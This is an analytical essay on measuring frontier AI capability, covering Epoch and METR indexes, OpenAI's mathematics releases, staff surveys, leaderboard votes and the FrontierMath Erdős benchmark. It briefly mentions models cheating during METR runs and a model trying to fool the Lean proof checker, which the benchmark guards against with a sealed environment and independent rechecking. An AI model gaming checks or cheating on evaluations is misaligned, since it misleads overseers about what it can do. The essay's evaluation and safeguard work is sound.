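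The index is better at comparing models released years apart than at ranking the current leaders. In December 2025 data from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 154 points (interval 151.5 to 158.4), followed by GPT-5.2 with 152 (149.0 to 157.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 with 150 (146.6 to 152.6). These intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 was well below all of them, with 126 points (115 to 133). Some older and weaker models have very wide intervals, such as 66 to 101 for LLaMA-7B.

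Epoch concedes that giving each model a single number oversimplifies its ability. A vision benchmark and a coding benchmark both count toward the same score, even though a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Epoch also concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that estimates vary with how a model is tested.

### Anthropic's AECI

Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch's index, called AECI, which differs mainly in which models it covers and who can see the data. Because Epoch's data and code are public, Lewis could rerun the index with one of its statistical settings turned off to see what would change, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with AECI.

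AECI includes unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reproduces a graph from METR's assessment of Anthropic with points for models labelled Model 2, Model 3 Early and Model 4. To recompute those points, an outsider would need each model's score on each benchmark, and only people with access to an unreleased model can produce its scores. For one evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, about five times as many as Epoch's first index used (METR, 2026). But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's later assessment have little more than the finished graph.

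Readers can still question how METR drew the trend lines. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before, though METR is uncertain why. dprkay, a pseudonymous commenter, redrew the graph with different selections of models, and the points also fitted a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos line, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A critic would need the underlying scores, not just the graph, to check whether a few benchmarks account for the jump.

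### How METR turns human time into a scale

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and try to work as fast as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This average multiplies the times instead of adding them, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

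Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the three sources of tasks. SWAA consists of short software actions, HCAST of longer software tasks, and RE-Bench of research engineering problems. METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t))).

Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/a). A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope a of 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs reliable work.

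This approach depends on how long a task takes people being a good guide to how difficult it is for models. When METR introduced the method in 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. But it is far from a perfect predictor for any single task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

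A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour piece of office work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people it timed were new to the project. An employee who knows the code well would often be faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

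The estimates depend on debatable choices about the human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time, the period over which the best models' horizon doubles, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so the growth rate is unaffected. But an error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. This could happen if, for example, METR gave its longest tasks to unusually skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

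### How the scale ran out of long tasks

METR anticipated the problem and released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the update increased the number of tasks taking people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By February, however, METR (2026) was reporting that the larger suite was nearly saturated.

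Claude Opus 4.6 was the first clear case. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but she had to revisit that forecast by early March. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses.

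In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The interval is wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the point at which a model succeeds half the time to locate that point precisely. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve has to extend past the data, and the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Mythos Preview's whole interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, but the two models attempted the same tasks, so a direct comparison is more precise than the separate intervals suggest. METR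 could therefore be much more confident in ranking Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6 than in estimating the difference in hours.

The next model was even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. It also saw the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. Based on mixed evidence rather than a measurement on the scale, METR thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

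### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published a revised time-horizon chart with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year, growing three- to fourfold annually.

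The longer tasks let METR measure models that were too capable for the old suite, but the human completion times behind the scale have probably become less certain, because human baselines for such long tasks are expensive. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as "estimated". If errors in those estimates grow with task length, they would affect the doubling time as well as the individual horizons.

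METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

Press accounts of the evaluation-design task conflict. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But METR's grade for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Newsroom America also quotes, was "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's wording should take precedence over Faisal's summary, since METR did the grading. It is also compatible with Newsroom America's report, because a design can narrowly meet a minimum standard and still not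 be useful to a researcher. Models seem to have improved at designing evaluations over the year but were still not much help.

It's hard to turn these results into a trend. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that it will remain hard to establish trends on tasks that are difficult to check. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work with a checkable answer. Progress on choosing research directions could be slower, or it could follow a similar path from a lower starting point, and we can't determine which from two grades a year apart.

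### Tests for acceleration

Faster AI progress would matter greatly, especially if AI systems were causing it by speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

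Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, measured the error over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a developer that releases many small upgrades can appear to progress faster than one that releases a few large ones.

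On three of the four measures, other curves fit better than a single straight line. The best overall fit on these three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but the conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

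WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training has been most effective. Epoch acknowledges that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up similarly.

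In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster that October. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress on its index within two to three months, but a gradual change would probably take longer to detect.

### Whether the units are equal

All of these tests compare the sizes of steps, but Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A good unit represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

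The size of ECI's steps depends on the assumed curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. If Epoch had instead assumed a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second step would be about 1.65 times the first. Lewis notes that the two versions fit the benchmark data about equally well, each explaining 86% to 87% of the variation.

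This choice affects the overall results only modestly. Lewis is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch's formula can allow for new benchmarks being harder or steeper, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

Lewis thinks this could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. In METR's suite, SWAA supplies roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks and HCAST most of the rest, and models' progress also appears to speed up at about the point where they move from one to the other. If success on an HCAST task requires a long series of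 correct small steps, a slight improvement on each step produces a large improvement on the whole task. ECI and METR's horizon could then show the same acceleration because they share a distortion. Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive", since steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

Lewis proposes that the scale itself bends at about the level that the best models had reached in 2024. The bend has to be in the scale at that level because stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight trend into a gentle curve, but it can't create a sharp bend on a particular date. Developers reached that level at different times, so if the scale is at fault, each developer's trend should bend at about the same score, even if the developer reached it a year late. If reasoning training caused a real acceleration, the bend should come when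 each developer adopted it. This could be checked with Epoch's public data, but the check couldn't distinguish the two explanations if developers all adopted reasoning training at similar scores.

Time horizons show more clearly why equal steps on a scale may not represent equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, the 426-minute increase between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is about 1.3 doublings. That seems more reasonable, but choosing the scale for that reason means relying on our intuition.

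*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that even doublings of the time horizon don't represent equal improvements. Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. A model therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

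The unit also depends on whom METR timed. Lewis points out that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed its engineers on those tasks instead, it would have recorded much shorter task times and a shorter horizon for the same models.

Lewis's argument doesn't undermine conclusions about order. If one model beats another across many benchmarks, it is probably more capable on any reasonable scale. The argument also doesn't undermine statements about the tasks themselves. The claim that the horizon on METR's suite doubles every 3.6 months may be inaccurate for other reasons, but it doesn't require a unit of capability, because the horizon is measured in hours. The argument does undermine claims that one model is twice as capable as another, or that one upgrade was a bigger advance than another, unless there is reason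 to think that the scale's steps are equal.

The choice of scale matters for at least one safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Having read METR's assessment, she thinks the company has already crossed it. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next. Progress on the index is 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If true capability were the square of the index, the ratio would be about 2.2. If it were the logarithm of the index minus 80, the ratio would be about 1.2. All three scales rank the models in the same order, but progress doubles on only one of them. A policy like this needs to name its scale and give a better reason for choosing it than convenience.

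Converting scores from one scale to another adds uncertainty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real company work is messier than METR's tasks, but a gap that large makes the converted figures a poor guide to what models can do on the job.

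### Someone still has to run the model

Measuring a time horizon requires a lot of access to the model. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a harness. It then runs the model six times on each test task, for about 1,000 runs. It restarts runs that break and checks for cheating and for runs that exhausted their budget. This takes at least one to two weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days of access through an API and ran only a small number of tests to supplement what Anthropic told it.

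Because an index can reuse scores that others have produced, it can place a model that no outside evaluator has used, if the developer runs standard benchmarks on it and publishes the scores. Epoch's table, for example, includes PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher, three older language models from Google and DeepMind that it lists as unreleased. The placement is only as reliable as the published scores, and if the developer publishes none, the model cannot be placed.

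## Anecdotes, showcase results and user votes

When neither benchmarks nor indexes can rank the leading models, people judge which developer is ahead using evidence that was not designed for ranking models. They look at the results developers choose to show and listen to people who have used the models. Websites also compile league tables from ordinary users' votes on pairs of answers.

### One success against many failures

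One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something at all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's work on the unit distance problem, a geometry question posed by Paul Erdős, as an existence proof in this sense. The same logic applies to dangerous capabilities, where one working attack on a well-defended system shows that a model can carry out such attacks.

An evaluator learns much less from failures than from successes. A model that solves 5% of some class of problems will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time. The evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and the conclusion would hold only for that harness and budget. If a developer hasn't announced any successes, the evidence is weaker still, because outsiders don't know whether it tried.

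*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) collected open problems expected to be too hard for public models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two hours on each problem, and none of its solutions passed the paper's checks. OpenAI's internal models, running in the company's own harness, returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and the paper counts ten as genuine.

The internal models may have been much stronger, but the harnesses also differed, and the computing budgets may have too. OpenAI began these tests in July, when Astra was itself an internal model. Some of the ten solutions could therefore have come from a model similar to the one that scored zero.

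This asymmetry makes it hard to rank models by showcase results. A success shows that one developer's model can do at least that much, but a rival that has reported no such result may have a model that can do as much or more.

### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. The company grouped them into 372 families, which can each include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Another result rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians had never been able to exclude them. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes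 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

A few of the manuscripts had errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the company revised another fourteen within days. But many of the results came with a Lean certificate, a proof written so that the Lean program can check every step. Outsiders can write certificates for the others without access to the model, as *Turing Agent* (2026) did for several results in theoretical computer science. The release is therefore very strong evidence that the model can do important mathematics.

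How often it succeeds is a separate question, and OpenAI disclosed more about this than developers usually do. The model attempted approximately 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and solutions of special cases for another 27%, and that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Those percentages give several possible success rates:

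| What counts as a success | Families | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean certificate by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

These calculations treat each family as one problem. The withdrawals hardly matter, since losing three whole families would only reduce the first figure to 9.2%. The rounding matters more, because the first figure would be 10.6% if the model attempted 3,500 problems and 8.3% if it attempted 4,500. The last row measures how much had been formally checked by then, and the true share of correct results is almost certainly higher.

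These percentages cannot be used to rank the model against others, because they depend heavily on which problems it tried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. It solved 9 of the 87 (10.3%) that remained after the researchers excluded problems that were already solved or unclear. This earlier model had a higher raw success rate than the one that proved the Unique Games Conjecture, but its list left out the famous problems, many of which were among OpenAI's 4,000.

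Leech and colleagues also contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference is not a good reason to conclude that OpenAI's models had become five times worse.

The disclosures about computing and cost have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. But this average leaves out the computing spent on failed problems. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the total per published result would be about 11 times as high, or 32 hours and between $1,100 and $11,000. Failures could easily use more than successes, since a model may stop when it finds a proof but otherwise continue until its budget runs out.

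The average also obscures results that took much more time or money. The work on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, the model had little human guidance while it worked. But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten. For the other 362 families, readers have to rely on the company's general description.

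### Tao's four objections and a fifth

The mathematician Terence Tao had criticised this kind of evidence before the October release. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he observes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability had come from uncontrolled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) divides his criticism into four shortcomings and adds a fifth.

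The first is that developers announce their successes and not their failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that day that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Three weeks later, Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. That would be a success rate of 2%, but the rumour was second-hand and Persiflage wasn't sure how good the source was. OpenAI gave a total in October, which dealt with much of this objection.

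The second shortcoming is that the cost and the number of attempts are unknown. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Even a published cost can be hard to interpret. In August, OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The sentence, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could refer to all ten results together, but Willison took it to mean each one. If Willison was right, if the rumour was true, and if each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $1 million, or $100,000 per solved problem. If $2,000 covered all ten solutions and the other assumptions hold, it spent about $100,000 in total, or $10,000 per solved problem.

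The third is human help. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the people behind these projects are probably good mathematicians, whose prompts may have steered the search. In August, people also worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. A single prompt leaves less room for steering, but it can still contain a hint, such as which of two equivalent versions of a problem is easier to solve.

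The fourth is overlap with earlier literature. An open problem has no complete published solution for a model to copy, but its solution may need only a small change to a known method. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, writes that many of the ones AI solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He considers a few others, including the unit distance problem, a watershed.

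Experts need time to work out which kind of solution they are looking at. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) began this work for 38 prominent families from the October release, recording the closest earlier work that each manuscript failed to cite. Such an overlap makes it harder to tell how much of a result came from the model's ability and how much from its having read the right paper. It doesn't make the result worthless, since using earlier work is a normal part of research.

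Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming: nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. This is the most serious shortcoming for ranking models. Even if OpenAI had published every prompt and every failed attempt in October, readers would still not have known how Anthropic's or Google's best model would have done on the same 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on the Riemann hypothesis are tempting to compare directly. The hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's October result excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. About six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician's proof of the full hypothesis, clearly the stronger theorem, appeared as a Lean formalisation reportedly 17 million lines long.

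The theorem shows that Anthropic's researchers and model, working together, could do something in November that OpenAI had not announced. It doesn't show that Anthropic's model was stronger. Anyone working on the problem in November could read OpenAI's October papers, and OpenAI's models may have improved in the meantime. The two companies may also have spent very different amounts of computing and expert time.

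An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about publication asked developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. OpenAI refused, arguing that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and science. The mathematicians had good reasons to worry about a field whose main results come from systems they can't examine. But if OpenAI had complied, the public would have known even less about what its internal models can do. Controlled tests such as First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős address the fifth objection by giving several models the same problems, but they can include only models that the testers can run.

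### Staff surveys and executives' opinions

Developers also rely on opinion when they decide whether a model is safe to release. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, in which case its policy required stronger safeguards. According to the system card (the developer's report on the model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with a better harness and tools.

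At first, eleven people thought that three months of work would probably not be enough, three thought it probably would, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic contacted the five people in the last two groups, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. All five then said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or that they had become more pessimistic on reflection. The share of respondents who thought the model could reach the threshold fell from 31% to zero.

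It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask about inconsistent answers, but it describes following up only with the five people whose answers pointed towards stricter safeguards. Such a check can lower the count but not raise it. If some of the five had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too. thezvi also suspects that the five took the call as a reminder of how important it was not to answer yes. There is no direct evidence of pressure, but Anthropic could have avoided the suspicion by contacting all 16 or by having an outsider do it.

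thezvi's other objection is to the question itself, which asked whether the replacement was more likely than not. Suppose all 16 people thought there was a 30% chance. Every one of them would answer no, and the survey would report 0 of 16, even though the staff saw a substantial risk that the model was over the threshold. A survey meant to rule out a capability should ask for probabilities. More respondents wouldn't fix this, and they would add less information than their number suggests, because colleagues use the same tools and hear the same opinions.

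The staff's estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Variation that large between people would hide most differences between two successive models, unless the same people rated both on similar work.

Still, the staff had used Opus 4.6 on real projects and noticed weaknesses that an automated test could miss. They found that the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and revise its plans when it got new information. These observations are useful evidence of what the model lacked, but much weaker evidence of whether it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to cleanly rule out that it had.

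Executives' statements about AI models are harder to use as evidence, because executives have an interest in the ranking. One exception was reported by International Business Times UK. On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, an unreleased model from his company xAI, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders couldn't test Grok 4.8 at the time, but Musk presumably knew the model well, and he had an interest in saying the opposite.

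An admission like this is stronger evidence than a boast. Suppose an executive whose model is behind admits it 20% of the time, and one whose model is not behind says so only 2% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds that the model is behind by 10. If executives claim to lead 90% of the time when they do and 60% of the time when they don't, a boast multiplies the odds that they lead by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is probably real.

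Musk's remark is therefore decent evidence of how the two models rank. It doesn't show how far behind Grok 4.8 was, or on what kind of work. Musk also predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. This prediction deserves much less weight, since the head of a company would say such a thing whether or not it was likely to come true.

Models' estimates of their own ability are also unreliable. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave each of its 87 conjectures at least a 50% chance of being solved, which implies at least 43 solutions, but it solved nine.

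### How votes become ratings

User votes are more systematic than testimony, because thousands of people compare models without knowing which is which. The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

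The site turns these votes into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess players. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is essentially the item response formula with an opposing model in place of a test item. A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. For a 10-point lead, about 4,800 direct votes between the two models are needed for the expected margin over 50% to be twice its standard error. A popular site can collect that many, and it can also use votes comparing each of the two models with opponents they have in common.

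The ratings have no maximum, so they can't saturate in the same way as a benchmark. But they can still stop separating strong models if voters ask easy questions. Suppose two models do equally well on 80% of requests, so voters choose between them at random. On the other 20%, which are harder, voters prefer the stronger model 80% of the time. The stronger model then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56% of all votes, which gives it a rating lead of about 42 points. On the hard requests alone, its lead would be about 241 points.

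Voters also can't always tell which answer is right. They may prefer a confident, well-formatted wrong answer to a short correct one, and the most advanced models are increasingly used for work that few visitors could check. Since 2024, the site has published ratings that adjust for length and formatting, which reduces the effect of style but can't correct for errors that voters missed.

### Code names and private tests

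Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. In August 2025, for example, visitors voted on an image model called "nano-banana" before Google confirmed that the model was its own. This is one of the few ways the public can compare an unreleased model with its rivals. The developer gets feedback before the launch and can decide not to release a model that does badly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score.

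Publishing only the best variant's rating raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If the random error in each rating is 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested for this kind of error on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

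The site's operators objected that they keep collecting votes after a model's release, so lucky scores fade. That answers part of the problem, but the variants may also differ in how much voters like them. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-scoring of the 27 variants would appear about 45 points above the average variant. Roughly 9 of those points would be luck, which new votes would remove, and 36 would be real. The developer would have found the variant that best suits the site's voters, which might be more capable or just chattier.

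Llama 4's rankings suggest that this second effect can be large. Meta first entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers got much more data from the site than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with published weights received less than 30% between them. Developers can train on the requests and votes they receive. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the site. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on the kind of questions the site's visitors ask.

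In 2025, after the Llama 4 episode, the operators added the model's public version to the leaderboard, released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and tightened their rules to make results reproducible. They disputed parts of *The Leaderboard Illusion* but were open to changing how they choose which models compete. They did not agree to publish the scores of models that are never released, arguing that this makes no sense when the public can't test them.

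Private testing continued, including of Google's image model a few months later. The operators' argument is reasonable for people choosing a product, who have no use for the score of a model that isn't for sale. But it doesn't help people trying to measure the strongest systems, because only the site and the developer will know an internal model's result, even if thousands of people have voted on it.

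## Controlled tests on unpublished and unsolved problems

To compare the strongest models fairly, someone other than a developer has to choose the problems, set a common budget and record the failures along with the successes. The problems also have to be new to the models. In research mathematics, that means using results that a mathematician has proved but not yet published, or problems that nobody has solved. First Proof, a nonprofit project run by research mathematicians, uses unpublished results, and FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched on 1 September 2026, uses unsolved problems.

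### Grading answers that nobody knows

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 unsolved problems on his website. He judged that a person who solved any of them could publish the solution in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

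One of the conjectures is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 and 9. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so there is no answer key. Epoch AI instead states each conjecture in Lean, and the model has to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A disproof here could consist of three consecutive powerful numbers and their factors, while a proof would have to cover every case.

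Lean checks the steps of a proof, so the evaluator needs only the question, not a known answer. This rules out the wrong answer keys that distorted scores on the original FrontierMath.

A model might still try to fool the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this by running the model in a sealed environment without network access and letting out only the text of its proof. A separate program confirms that the theorem and all the definitions behind it match the original, rejects any unproved assumptions, and rechecks the proof from scratch.

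The weak point is the problem statement, because a model can correctly prove a Lean version that differs from what Erdős meant. Problem 741, for example, has several readings because "density" has several technical meanings. In an earlier project on 353 Erdős statements, an AI agent disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remains open. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch acknowledged at launch that some errors might remain.

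Requiring a formal proof also makes the task harder. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it, so the benchmark could substantially understate mathematical ability.

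Another Epoch benchmark of unsolved problems avoids this difficulty by asking only for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Most open problems don't fit this format because they call for a general proof. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind. Programs check the answers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers these programs for sale to anyone. A developer can therefore score an unreleased model without showing it to Epoch, though it can also keep the score to itself. As of June 2026, only OpenAI had bought access.

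### What a score near zero can separate

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

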